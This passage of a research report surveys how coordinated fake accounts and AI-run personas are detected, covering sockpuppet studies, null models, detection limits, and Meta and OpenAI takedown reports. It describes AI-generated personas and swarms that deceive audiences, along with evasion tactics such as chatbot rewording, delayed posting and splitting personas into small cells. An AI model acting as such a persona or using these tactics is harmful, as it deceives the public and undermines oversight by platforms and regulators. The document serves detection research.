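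A simulation can also make detection look harder than it is. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) inserted campaigns written by a language model into real messages from 195 Telegram channels and into a simulation of those channels. A method that compares the meaning of messages detected the loud campaigns in the real data. Every method failed in the simulation, because the simulated channels' ordinary messages were about 40 times more alike than real ones.

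The fox8 accounts were the only LLM-run accounts in these studies that were deceptive and on a live platform, and their operator carelessly published ChatGPT's refusals. The studies therefore give no reliable accuracy figure for detecting well-run personas that use current models.

### Finding sockpuppets

Someone who types every post by hand can still run several accounts, and the evidence then comes from comparing the accounts. They may share unusual spellings, connect from the same IP address, support each other in arguments, or never be active at the same moment.

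Kumar, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *An Army of Me*, studied nine discussion communities that used Disqus, a commenting service for websites. They treated accounts as sockpuppets of one person if the accounts had posted from the same IP address, in the same discussion and within 15 minutes of each other, at least three times. They excluded the most heavily used addresses, which unrelated people may share. They labelled 3,656 accounts as sockpuppets this way.

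The sockpuppets started fewer discussions than ordinary users, wrote shorter posts and used "I" more often. A classifier given one account at a time separated sockpuppets from ordinary users with an AUROC of 0.68. When given two accounts, it identified whether they belonged to the same person with an AUROC of 0.91. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these values correspond to catching about 5% of sockpuppets and 33% of same-person pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

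The better result is less useful than it looks because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. A forum with 1,000 accounts has 499,500 pairs, so a false-positive rate of 1% would link about 5,000 pairs of unrelated people. The labelling method would also have counted sockpuppets as ordinary accounts if their owner changed connection between accounts or never used two of them in the same discussion. Some of the accounts labelled as sockpuppets were not deceptive, since their owners made little effort to appear to be different users.

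Wikipedia investigates accounts that an editor already suspects, instead of comparing all pairs of accounts. Editors may use second accounts for some purposes, such as privacy, but not to pose as separate voices in a debate or to evade a ban. An editor who suspects such abuse opens a public case and lists evidence, such as edits in which two accounts make the same unusual change or defend each other with the same phrases.

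If the evidence justifies it, a CheckUser, one of a small group of vetted volunteers, can compare the accounts' IP addresses and browser details, which the site keeps for about three months. A match does not prove that one person runs the accounts, since a family or a university may share a connection, and different addresses do not rule it out, so the volunteers also consider the accounts' behaviour. This process is slow and misses sockpuppets that nobody suspects, but it avoids most of the false matches that a search of every pair of accounts would produce.

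### When one model writes for many people

Any reader can compare the writing styles of two accounts to judge whether one person runs both, but language models make this evidence weaker. Suppose a test of style matches 90% of pairs of texts by the same person and 0.1% of pairs by different people. A match is then 900 times as likely if one person wrote both texts. Suppose also that a fifth of a forum's users draft their posts with the same chatbot, and that its style makes all of their posts match. Two unrelated users will both belong to this group 4% of the time, so a match is only about 22 times as likely if one person wrote both texts. In a forum with 1,000 accounts, the 200 chatbot users form 19,900 matching pairs, even if none of them is a sockpuppet.

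People who do run several accounts can also hide this by having the chatbot rewrite each account's posts in a different style. Their own spelling and phrasing then disappear, and the test will match fewer than 90% of the pairs of accounts that share an owner.

Style matching is somewhat more useful if an operator gives one model the same instructions for every persona, because the texts may then share an odd structure or a rare phrase that ordinary users of the same chatbot do not produce. To recognise this, an observer has to compare the suspected accounts' texts with those of honest people who used the same model for the same task. A comparison with texts from before 2022 would only show that the accounts used a chatbot.

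Rewriting also leaves many of the operator's decisions unchanged. Someone who uses a chatbot to reword objections from five accounts still chooses which planning application to oppose, and may give the same wrong height for the building in all five. A shared mistake like this is better evidence than style that one person runs the accounts, unless it came from a leaflet that all the neighbours received.

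### Traces that better writing leaves untouched

An operator also needs accounts, devices, connections and often money, and a better language model does not change the records these leave. All three websites that fox8 promoted resolved to the same IP address. Two of the domain names were registered on 8 February 2023 and the third the next day. Anyone could look this up, although the registration records hid the owner's name.

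| Trace | What it may reveal | Who can usually see it | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website registration and hosting | Promoted sites have one owner | Anyone, in part | A web agency hosts many clients |
| Account registration | Accounts created in a batch, or with related emails or phone numbers | The platform; email and phone companies | A school signs up a class |
| IP addresses | Accounts use one connection | The platform or consultation site; internet providers | An office or library shares a connection |
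| Device and browser | One machine runs many accounts | The platform, consultation site or polling company | A family shares a computer |
| Payment | One card pays for several accounts | The platform; the payment company | An employer pays for its staff |

Technical traces such as a shared server can link accounts, but they rarely show whether the participants are genuine. An authorised agent that files comments for 500 real people may send them all from one server, which could leave the same technical record as an operator with 500 personas. Operators can also buy old accounts and spread their activity over many connections. This costs money and may leave further traces, such as a sudden change in an account's habits when a new owner takes over.

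Access to this evidence is very uneven. A council that runs its own consultation website can log connections and submission times, but it cannot see who paid for the tools behind a comment. A platform can combine registration, connection, device and payment records for every account it hosts. An outside researcher usually has only public posts, profiles and website records, so cannot check most of the evidence a platform uses to decide that an account is fake.

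## Detecting coordination between accounts

Outside researchers cannot see which accounts share a device or a payment card, but they can compare what accounts do in public. In statistical terms, accounts are coordinated if they behave more alike than independent participants would. This definition also covers honest campaigns. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had good results detecting coordination but only limited success telling authentic coordination from inauthentic.

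### From shared traces to clusters

Most studies follow a general procedure described in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020). The researcher guesses which traces an operator's accounts would have in common, such as the links they share, the times they post or the phrases they use, and calculates how similar each pair of accounts is on those traces. The usual measure, cosine similarity, is 0 for two accounts with nothing in common and 1 for two that use the same items in the same proportions. Rare items usually count for more than popular ones. The researcher then keeps only the most similar pairs, looks for groups of accounts that these pairs connect, and inspects those groups by hand.

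Pacheco and colleagues looked for coordinated accounts in five collections of Twitter data. In posts about the Hong Kong protests, they kept the 1% of account pairs with the most similar images and found three clusters containing 315 accounts, one for the protests and two against. In posts from around the 2018 US midterm elections, they linked accounts that had used an identical sequence of at least five hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on one day had 404 accounts, all posting through an app that tweeted at President Trump after deaths from gun violence. These accounts were coordinated, but they may well have belonged to real people who had signed up for the app. In two of the three collections where the researchers could check, most of the coordinated accounts had human-like bot scores, so a search for individual bots would have missed them.

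Keeping the most similar 1% of account pairs always flags some accounts, even in a debate where nobody coordinates. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) uses a strict filter to limit false positives and flags 34 accounts in the debate about that year's US election. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* (2020) measures coordination on a continuous scale instead of using a single cut-off. Neither approach shows how similar accounts would be if they acted independently. Pacheco and colleagues left a comparison with that baseline to future work, and other researchers have since added it.

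### What chance alone would produce

Suppose two accounts each share 20 links, chosen independently from 10,000 equally popular ones. Each of the second account's links has a 20 in 10,000 chance of matching one of the first account's, so the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.04 links. An overlap of five or more would be extremely unlikely by chance. But if both accounts choose from the same 100 popular articles, the expected overlap is 20 × 20 / 100, or 4 links, and an overlap of five or more is common.

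| Where the accounts find their links | Expected overlap | Chance of five or more in common | Pairs expected to reach five among 10,000 independent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 links equally | 0.04 | 3 in 10 billion | 0.01 |
| Half from 100 popular links, half from the rest | 1.01 | 1 in 1,300 | 37,000 |
| Only the 100 popular links | 4 | 36% | 18 million |

Each row uses a different null model, a statistical description of how genuine, independent participants would behave. The evidence is the same in every row, so the conclusion depends on the null model. The middle row is the easiest to misread. A 1 in 1,300 chance of an accidental match looks convincing for two accounts that someone already suspected, but a search of all 50 million pairs would find tens of thousands of accidental matches.

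Researchers can estimate popularity from the data by shuffling it. In *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026) in effect redistribute hashtags, links and reposts at random among accounts, while keeping each account's activity and each item's popularity about the same. They then check how often a random version of a pair of accounts is as similar as the real one. In data from a Cuban operation, two pairs of accounts each had a hashtag similarity of about 0.74. Fewer than 1% of the random versions were that similar for the less active pair, compared with over 90% for the more active pair. Between equally active accounts, the similarity that chance typically produces rises from about 0.2 at ten hashtags to above 0.9 at 500.

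The best version of this method had an average AUROC of about 0.75 on nine operations that platforms had identified. It was almost perfect on a Venezuelan operation but scored 0.34 on an Iranian one, where genuine accounts looked more coordinated than the operator's. About half of the operations' roughly 10,000 accounts were too inactive for the test. The method also ignores timing, topics and communities, so two people who share an unusual hobby could look coordinated.

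Detecting coordination from timing requires a separate null model of how often uncoordinated accounts act at about the same time. *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* (Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä, 2026) compares four such models on 26 operations. The two simplest spread actions evenly over a period of activity, so two people who both post at breakfast look coordinated. The third keeps each account's daily routine, but two people who react quickly to the same news still look coordinated. The fourth allows for this by drawing an account's action times from those of everyone who shared the same item. But when only two accounts in the data have shared an item, the baseline comes entirely from their own timing, and real coordination between them goes undetected. Null models that account for more innocent synchrony therefore also miss more of the operations.

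How researchers select data can also decide the result. In *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, Murtuza (2026) first tested for coordination between AI agents on a small German wiki using only pairs of edits already known to come from different agents. The observed count was therefore the highest possible, and the test could only come out significant. The corrected test found that agents followed up their own edits more often than chance predicts. But about 32% of the edits contained messages that agents were relaying to each other, so the test, which used only the author and time of each edit, missed coordination that was visible in the text.

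### Fans, activists and news events

Accounts run by real people often fail a test of independence. Fans share a singer's new video within minutes of its release, and activists agree on a hashtag and a time to use it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) attributes much of this alignment to emotional contagion and shared identity rather than deliberate strategy. News also aligns people's activity. In the Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, a tenth of all forwarded messages went out within about two minutes of the original.

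In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) compared ten campaigns from Twitter's archives with a random set of users and with groups that coordinate legitimately (members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament and academics who study security). Their classifier achieved an F1 score of 0.98 on new activity by campaigns it had already seen. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On unfamiliar campaigns and communities, the score fell to 0.71, mainly because the classifier produced more false positives.

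Evidence of coordination can disappear when a study adds a comparison group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations*, reported deliberate cooperation between the operations of thirteen states. Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, repeated the search with a comparison group of genuine accounts that had discussed the same topics at the same time. They ran 197 tests and found no significant link between any two states. Accounts from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had seemed suspiciously attentive to Qatari ones, but a difference at least as large would arise by chance about half the time. Because the test compares whole groups of accounts, it could miss a handful that did cooperate across borders.

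The best comparison group for a suspicious campaign is a genuine campaign of the same kind. An official who compares 3,000 objections to a road scheme with ordinary council correspondence will find coordination whether or not the campaign is genuine, because genuine campaigns are organised too. Comparing the objections with those that a known residents' group organised against an earlier scheme could show whether they are unusual for a genuine campaign.

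### Swarms that vary their behaviour

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that language models will weaken these methods. They describe swarms of AI-run personas that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Detectors look for behaviour too similar to be independent, but realistic profile pictures, local slang and varied posting rhythms can "circumvent the synchrony that older detectors flag". Filippo Menczer, a co-author, helped develop the standard detection method.

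Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring for unusual coordination as the first line of defence against swarms of AI personas. They don't expect it to catch every swarm, but think it would make attacks more complicated and expensive. They acknowledge that operators could train swarms to imitate the statistics of a real grassroots movement, and that real movements come in bursts that are hard to distinguish from a swarm. They don't test a detector against a swarm, but two simulations show which traces such personas leave.

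Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 50 agents run by a language model in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*. Ten agents had instructions to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed. In one version, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In another they also knew their teammates, and in a third they met every five rounds to vote on strategy. Each version ran three times for 50 rounds.

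| Measure | Campaigners who knew only the goal | Campaigners who knew their teammates | Campaigners who voted on strategy | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaigners' reposts that went to each other | 82% | 96% | 94% | Not applicable |
| Similarity of wording | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The campaigning agents were much more alike than the ordinary users, although no human told them how to coordinate. This is evidence against the idea that swarms automatically look like independent people. But the agents had no reason to avoid detection, and an operator could give them one. The figures for ordinary users also combine supporters and opponents, who differ more than a group of sincere supporters would. Agents who didn't know their teammates wrote almost as similarly as those who planned together, so the similarity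 of wording mostly reflects a shared goal, which real activists also have.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis's TeleTwin tests on real Telegram messages show how much each disguise helps. Each two-week campaign used 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover and, in most versions, four that pushed an invented claim. The researchers tested 20 combinations of wording, timing, links, size and intensity, generating each three times. The table gives the AUROC for telling fake channels from real ones.

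| What the detector compares | Campaign that leaves the trace | Campaign that hides or weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 if channels copy each other | 0.36–0.53 if each rewords the message |
| Posting times | 0.95–0.97 if they post within five minutes | 0.42–0.54 if they spread posts over six hours |
| Links | 1.00 if they share a link | No better than guessing without one |
| Similar words | 0.86–0.93 for reworded claims that name an organisation | 0.74–0.80 for vague rumours |
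| Similar meaning | 1.00 with four campaign posts a day | 0.87–0.94 with one, about a vague rumour |

Comparing meanings worked even when half of the fake channels wrote in Russian and half in English. A quiet campaign was much harder to find than its AUROC implies. When each fake channel published one campaign post a day, on average at most one of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign. For the harder of the two quiet campaigns, a threshold that caught 80% of the fake channels also flagged 16.6% of the real ones. With 195 real channels, that is about 32 false alarms for 8 correct flags.

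The false alarms fell unevenly across political groups. The detector flagged 30% of the channels with alternative views on geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the eight Israeli ones. Channels that relayed the same news agencies or repeated the same official line were the most likely to be mistaken for a coordinated campaign.

TeleTwin probably makes detection by meaning look easier than it would be in a real dispute. Its claims were invented, so no sincere channel was already arguing for them. In a real planning dispute, an operator's personas would be repeating what hundreds of residents believe. People persuaded by a campaign may also start to resemble its members. In a fully simulated version of TeleTwin, 15 ordinary channels repeated a campaign's claims after fake channels joined their feeds, and the detector flagged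 11 of the 15. This is weak evidence of the effect, because the detector flagged more than half of all ordinary channels in that simulation.

### What varied wording leaves behind

The operator's choice of targets can expose personas that take part in several debates. If 1 in 1,000 people who comment on a Welsh wind farm also comment on an unrelated banking rule, about three of 3,000 genuine wind farm commenters would appear in both debates. Fifty more accounts appearing in both would stand out, however differently they wrote. An operator can prevent this by creating new personas for each debate, but then none of them has a history that makes it credible.

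Timing is easy to disguise, as the six-hour delay in TeleTwin showed. A longer delay may make the posts ineffective, because comments have to arrive before a consultation closes and replies have to appear while people are still reading. Genuine participants respond to the same deadlines, so a surge on the last day is weak evidence of coordination unless it is larger than the surges in comparable consultations.

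Stance is harder to vary. Personas can give different reasons and disagree about side issues, but if half of them argue for the other side, the campaign cancels itself out. Genuine supporters also take the same side, however, so a more revealing sign would be a group of accounts that all change sides on the same day with no news to explain it.

Patterns of support between accounts may be the most useful trace. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaigners directed 82–96% of their reposts to each other. An operator can forbid such reposts, but the campaign then loses some of its reach because it depends on strangers to spread its posts. A single persuasive persona might still have influence without any help.

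*Beyond Content* (2026) argues that the timing and structure of behaviour are more stable signals than message content, though they may still differ a lot between operators. According to *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), detectors that use text, patterns of spread or both reach an average F1 of 0.84–0.92 on the operator whose accounts they were trained on, but only 0.52–0.55 on a different one. A detector therefore needs to look for any unexpected dependence between accounts, because a new operator may behave differently from earlier ones.

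### How large a hidden group must be

Even with a perfect null model, a small or weakly coordinated group can be impossible to find. Suppose every pair of accounts gets a score for how surprising its shared behaviour is, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 if the accounts are independent. Iannucci and colleagues use −ln *p* − 1, where *p* is the chance that an independent pair would match at least as closely. A match with a chance of 1 in 20 scores about 2. If *k* of *n* accounts coordinate, the pairs inside the group have a higher average score, *μ*. In a table of all pairs, their scores form a small block, which mathematicians call a planted submatrix.

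The simplest test adds up all the scores. Among 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs, and chance moves their total by about 7,100, the square root of 50 million. A group of 500 accounts contains 124,750 pairs, so it raises the total by the same amount if its average score is only 0.057. A group of 20 contains 190 pairs and would need an average of 37. For small groups it is better to use a spectral test, which looks for the strongest single pattern in the table. At least one of these two fast tests works if

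*μ* > the smaller of √*n* / (*k* − 1) and, approximately, √2 × *n*/*k*²

A slower method could examine every possible group of the right size. But there are about 4 × 10^61 groups of 20 among 10,000 accounts, and some of them will have high scores by chance, which puts a limit on this method too. Iannucci and colleagues show that no test of any kind is reliable if

*μ* < the smaller of √(2 ln(*n*/*k*) / (*k* − 1)) and √2 × *n*/*k*²

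"Not reliable" here means that the chance of a false alarm and the chance of missing the group add up to at least 34%. For 10,000 accounts, the formulas give these limits:

| Coordinated accounts | No test is reliable if the average score is below | A fast test works if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Between the two limits for 20 accounts, the group may leave enough evidence for an exhaustive search but not for either fast test. An operator can exploit this by dividing 500 personas into 25 cells of 20. The cells contain 4,750 coordinated pairs, so the average score has to reach about 1.5, instead of 0.057 for a single group of 500, before a test of the total can detect them.

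The result for large groups also depends on an unrealistically accurate null model. In a typical network from the 26 operations, the null model that kept daily routines gave pairs of ordinary accounts an average score of 0.005 instead of 0. Over 50 million pairs, this error adds 250,000 to the total, about 35 times the chance variation. An observer would conclude that a large group was coordinating even if there was none.

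If a group coordinates equally strongly on *M* independent traces, such as links, hashtags and replies, combining them lowers every limit by a factor of √*M*, so four traces halve the limits. The gain was much smaller in the real operations. A typical pair of accounts had something in common on only one or two of the seven traces, and different traces involved different members of the operation. The combined traces made an operation easy to detect only if one trace alone already did.

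The spectral method identified the operations' accounts with a median F1 of 0.39–0.48 (depending on the null model) where the theory predicted that a fast test would work, and at most 0.04 elsewhere. These figures somewhat overstate its performance, because the researchers gave the method the number of accounts to look for.

Searches for dense clusters nearly always found one, whether or not it was the operation. With the null model based on daily routines, 51 networks fell below the detection limit for any test. A simple search still found a group denser than chance in 47 of them, but the group it found matched the operation better than a random choice in only 15. Ordinary accounts also form clusters, so a statistically significant cluster is poor evidence of an operation.

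The simplest null models, which ignore daily routines and viral news, recovered the operations best. This suggests that these operators made little effort to blend in. Iannucci and colleagues point out that platforms supplied the list of operations, so any that were better hidden may be missing from it.

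## What takedown reports reveal and what they miss

Most tests of coordination detectors use operations from takedown reports, in which platforms or AI companies describe networks they found and removed. Companies can see connections, payments and prompts that outsiders can't, so their reports are the best public evidence of how real operators work, but the reports cover only operations that somebody caught.

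### How companies find networks

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses expert investigators to find new kinds of behaviour and automated systems to detect violations at scale, according to its *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025). An investigation may start from suspicious activity in a region, a tip from another company, or signs that a network Meta removed has come back. Meta then tries to remove the whole network for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, whatever opinions its accounts post.

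OpenAI can see what ChatGPT users ask for, including any instructions, drafts and staff reports they paste in, but not where the text goes afterwards, so its investigators search the web for matching posts. A platform that hosts the posts can see them and their audience but usually not how the operator produced them, so each company can supply evidence the other lacks.

A takedown report typically gives a network's probable origin, its targets, the number of accounts removed, the size of their following and any spending on advertisements. Meta also publishes technical indicators that other investigators can search for, but it seldom explains which clue exposed a particular network. Omitting this keeps operators from learning what to avoid but also prevents outsiders from checking how reliable the detection method is.

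### Generative AI in every network

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, mainly covers the first half of the year. Meta identified some form of generative AI use in every coordinated network it describes, ranging from profile photos to automated production of text, images and video. The report gives sizes for twelve networks, and this table includes seven of them. The account figures combine Facebook and Instagram accounts but exclude Facebook Pages, the public profiles that organisations use.

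| Origin and main targets | Accounts removed | Followers of its Pages | Followers on Instagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; France, Britain and six other countries | 1,259 | 32,500 | 248,000 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 111 | 23,600 | 77,200 |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria; Europe and the United States | 88 | No Pages removed | 500 |
| Russia; Armenia | 38 | 9,600 | 10,400 |
| Iran; United States | 35 | No Pages removed | 79,400 |
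| Russia; mainly France | 15 | 200 | 200 |
| France and Spain; France and seven African countries | 14 | 184,200 | 5,400 |

The number of accounts in a network is a poor guide to the size of its audience. The network in the last row had only 14 accounts, but they ran 24 Pages and spent about $21,400 on advertisements. It first attracted followers with patriotic advertisements that avoided politics, then posted political content. The network from Ukraine and Bulgaria had six times as many accounts but very few followers.

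Half of the twelve networks had 34 accounts or fewer. In a debate with thousands of participants, statistical tests on public behaviour would find such small groups only if they coordinated very strongly. Meta probably relied heavily on its private records to find these networks, but some operators now try to avoid leaving evidence there too. The Iranian network aimed at the United States connected only through American and Canadian IP addresses, and the one aimed at Azerbaijan used separate staff and devices for each of its invented news brands.

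Meta uses the term "full-stack synthetic personas" for invented people whose photos, videos, biographies and published work are all AI-generated. A small Russian network aimed mainly at France presented them as analysts, journalists and former officials of a fabricated think tank, the International Burke Institute. Its Instagram accounts showed the same nonexistent people in photos and speaking to the camera. The operators also uploaded fabricated research papers to real academic sites. A reader who compared a persona's photo, video and biography would find them consistent.

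The Israeli network, which Meta believes worked for several clients, used AI for volume instead. Groups of automated accounts wrote relevant comments under its main accounts' posts to make them look popular. This network had almost three-quarters of the accounts in the twelve networks.

About a year earlier, Meta judged that its behavioural and technical defences were still robust against operations that used AI. It now writes that the underlying dynamics "have shifted in ways that warrant close attention", because AI has gone from an occasional tool to a nearly standard one. It has not yet seen operators extensively use AI agents that plan and carry out tasks on their own. Meta still says that behavioural detection works, since behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis exposed the networks in the report.

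The networks in the report show that Meta can still catch some operators who use AI, but not what share of them it catches. The report would list the same networks even if Meta had missed nine times as many others. Measuring the sensitivity of its methods would require knowing how many it missed, or planting test accounts and counting how many it finds.

### What gave OpenAI's operators away

OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale to rate most of the influence operations it exposes. Nimmo (2020) argued in *The Breakout Scale* that investigators cannot measure changes in opinion while an operation is running, but can follow its message from one community to another. In Category 1, the message stays in one community on one platform. In Category 2, it either spreads between communities on one platform or appears on several platforms without spreading. In Category 3, it spreads on several platforms,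 in Category 4 the mainstream media pick it up, and in Category 5 celebrities or politicians amplify it. An operation reaches Category 6 if it leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or if it calls for violence.

The table covers seven operations from three OpenAI reports published in 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August). OpenAI gave most of the operations their names.

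| Operation | Clues to who ran it | Audience that OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolling Stone (February): defended an alleged Russian cult leader held in Argentina | Facebook listed managers of its "Argentine" news Pages in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan | Single-digit reactions to typical posts; some articles in regional news outlets | Low 4 |
| No Bell (February): praised Russia and attacked the West in Africa | A manager's instructions in Russian | About 3,000 followers for its largest Page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
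| Fish Food (February): wrote posts for the Russian network Rybar | Generated text matched posts by accounts with no declared link to Rybar | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| Cyber special operations (February): attacked critics of the Chinese government | Staff reports that the user asked ChatGPT to polish | Mostly no reactions from real users | None |
| Data Center Bandwagon (June): blamed American data centres for electricity prices | Prompts in Chinese for comments by supposed Americans; work reports | Little genuine engagement | None of its own |
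| Tech and Tariffs (June): criticised American technology policy | Prompts in Chinese that called the accounts a "water army" | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| International Burke Institute (August) | Prompts in Russian that asked ChatGPT to hide signs of Russian | Few views for typical posts; 10,000–20,000 subscribers for most Telegram channels | Low 3 |

These clues came mostly from the operators' working language, instructions and office paperwork rather than the style of the finished posts. Where wording did help, as with the Burke Institute, it wasn't ChatGPT's. An article on the institute's website called Germany's former "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. OpenAI's investigators also found that 34 of the 36 articles they checked on the site had been copied from elsewhere.

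An operator who runs an open model on their own computers leaves no prompts for OpenAI to read. The "cyber special operations" came close to this. A user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. Weeks later the same user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead. OpenAI found matching posts online, but ChatGPT did not appear to have written them. The user's reports mentioned hundreds of staff and locally run Chinese models. If the user had edited the reports without ChatGPT, OpenAI might never have learned of the plan.

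The June report also needs to be read with some care because OpenAI has a commercial interest in data centres. OpenAI acknowledges in the report that the operators exploited concerns Americans already had, and it found no sign that the campaign shifted opinion. Finding a few fake accounts on one side of a debate is not evidence that the other participants on that side are fake.

### What a rating measures

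The scale rates an operation by the kinds of places its message reaches, so a higher rating does not always mean a larger audience. Fish Food rated below Trolling Stone, even though Rybar's main Telegram channel has some 1.4 million subscribers and Trolling Stone's Pages typically had a few hundred followers. Trolling Stone rated higher because some of its articles appeared on Argentine news sites. Nimmo warns that the ratings measure potential impact, since a politician may repeat an operation's claim in a debate and have it rejected.

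Follower counts can also mislead. In an earlier case, OpenAI found an X account with 17,000 followers that had posted for three days in 2014 under another name and then posted nothing until 2024. Its operator had probably taken over an old account, so the followers may never have chosen to read its political posts.

Fish Food gives a rare look at why some posts spread. A user generated seven tweets with one prompt, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most-viewed tweet, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than two thousand times as many views as the least-viewed, from an account with 827. The same user, prompt and model produced all six, so differences in the writing can hardly explain the gap. Six tweets are too few to measure the effect of an account's following, but they support OpenAI's view that an operator's reach depends more on access to an audience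 than on AI.

*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* considers the scale appropriate for operations that seek virality but limited for others. The operator of an LLM persona that sends one persuasive comment to a regulator may not want any public attention. If nobody repeats the comment, it stays in Category 1 unless the regulator acts on it, and even then the persona's part in the decision may never be discovered.

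### Why caught operations may be unusual

For years, takedown reports mostly described failed influence operations. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the five operations OpenAI exposed in May 2024 rated above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures impact from 1 to 6. Such ratings do not prove that AI-assisted influence operations are ineffective.

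OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes a Russian operation, Dark Clark, and an Iranian one, Bogus Bylines. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media*, reports that OpenAI rated Dark Clark 5 and Bogus Bylines 4. Dark Clark ran a supposed Latin American think tank whose local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. It released a fake recording in which a Bolivian water company employee claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz, which the government denied. Bogus Bylines used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, though the articles often drew few comments.

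A denial proves that a claim reached officials, but not that the public believed it. These two cases also do not prove that operators have become more successful since 2024, because OpenAI may have become better at finding operations that work through news outlets, or earlier ones may have gone unnoticed.

Takedown reports are subject to selection bias because well-run operations may be harder to catch. Suppose that 20 of 100 operations reach a wide audience and the other 80 fail to. If the successful operations are also the careful ones, companies might catch 60 of the 80 failures and only 2 of the 20 successes. Their reports would then describe 62 operations, 97% of them failures, when the true share is 80%.

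Takedown reports can also overstate the success rate, because a large audience attracts journalists, complaints and investigators. An operation like Dark Clark, which prompted fact-checks and official denials, is easier to notice than one whose posts nobody reads. If companies caught 18 of the 20 successes and 24 of the failures, 43% of the operations in their reports would be successful. Nobody knows which effect is stronger, so researchers cannot work out the success rate of all operations from the published cases.

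Early removal also lowers engagement. One Iranian network began targeting English speakers in summer 2025, and Meta removed it in the last quarter of the year, before it had built a real audience, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). Its low engagement may show that the takedown worked, but it doesn't show how many people the network would have reached by the following summer. Another Iranian network, aimed at the United States, lasted long enough to gain 79,400 followers. Meta described its reach as "moderate" and its engagement as "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*. The network failed to recruit any politicians or news outlets as collaborators.

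An operator's own records avoid part of this bias because they include posts that no company detected. The Chinese user's unit counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The unit had little reason to understate its success, so its count is better evidence of failure than a platform's figures. Still, OpenAI could not verify the count, and the unit was discovered only because one member was careless, so more careful units may get better results.

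### Removed accounts and active accounts

Counts of removed accounts do not measure how common fake accounts are on a platform. Meta's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under the European Union's Code of Conduct on Disinformation, states that Meta acted against 692 million fake Facebook accounts worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It also estimates that fake accounts made up about 4% of Facebook's daily active people in the third quarter and 5% in the fourth. Removals rose by about 60%, while the estimated share rose by about one percentage point.

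The figures differ because one is a count of accounts removed over three months and the other is an estimate of how many are active on a typical day. If a spammer creates a million accounts a day and Meta removes each one after a minute, Meta removes 90 million in 90 days, but only about 700 exist at any moment. If another operator creates 1,000 accounts a day and each survives for 100 days, Meta removes only 90,000 in 90 days, but 100,000 exist at any moment. The second operator matters far more to users, even though the spammer accounts for nearly all the removals.

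An estimate of the share of active accounts that are fake is more useful than a count of removals for judging how many fake accounts people encounter, because it includes accounts that Meta has not yet removed. But such an estimate normally depends on reviewers recognising the fakes in a sample of active accounts, so a persona that fools them counts as a person. A daily figure also omits dormant accounts until they become active. Meta's August report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, which Meta believes somebody was storing for later use.

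The 5% estimate covers fake accounts of every kind on Facebook, whether or not they discuss politics, so it does not measure the share of political discussion that false participants write. The twelve networks in Meta's August report had 1,713 Facebook and Instagram accounts in total, about one for every million fake accounts that Meta acted against on Facebook in the second half of 2025.

### Estimating how many networks nobody found

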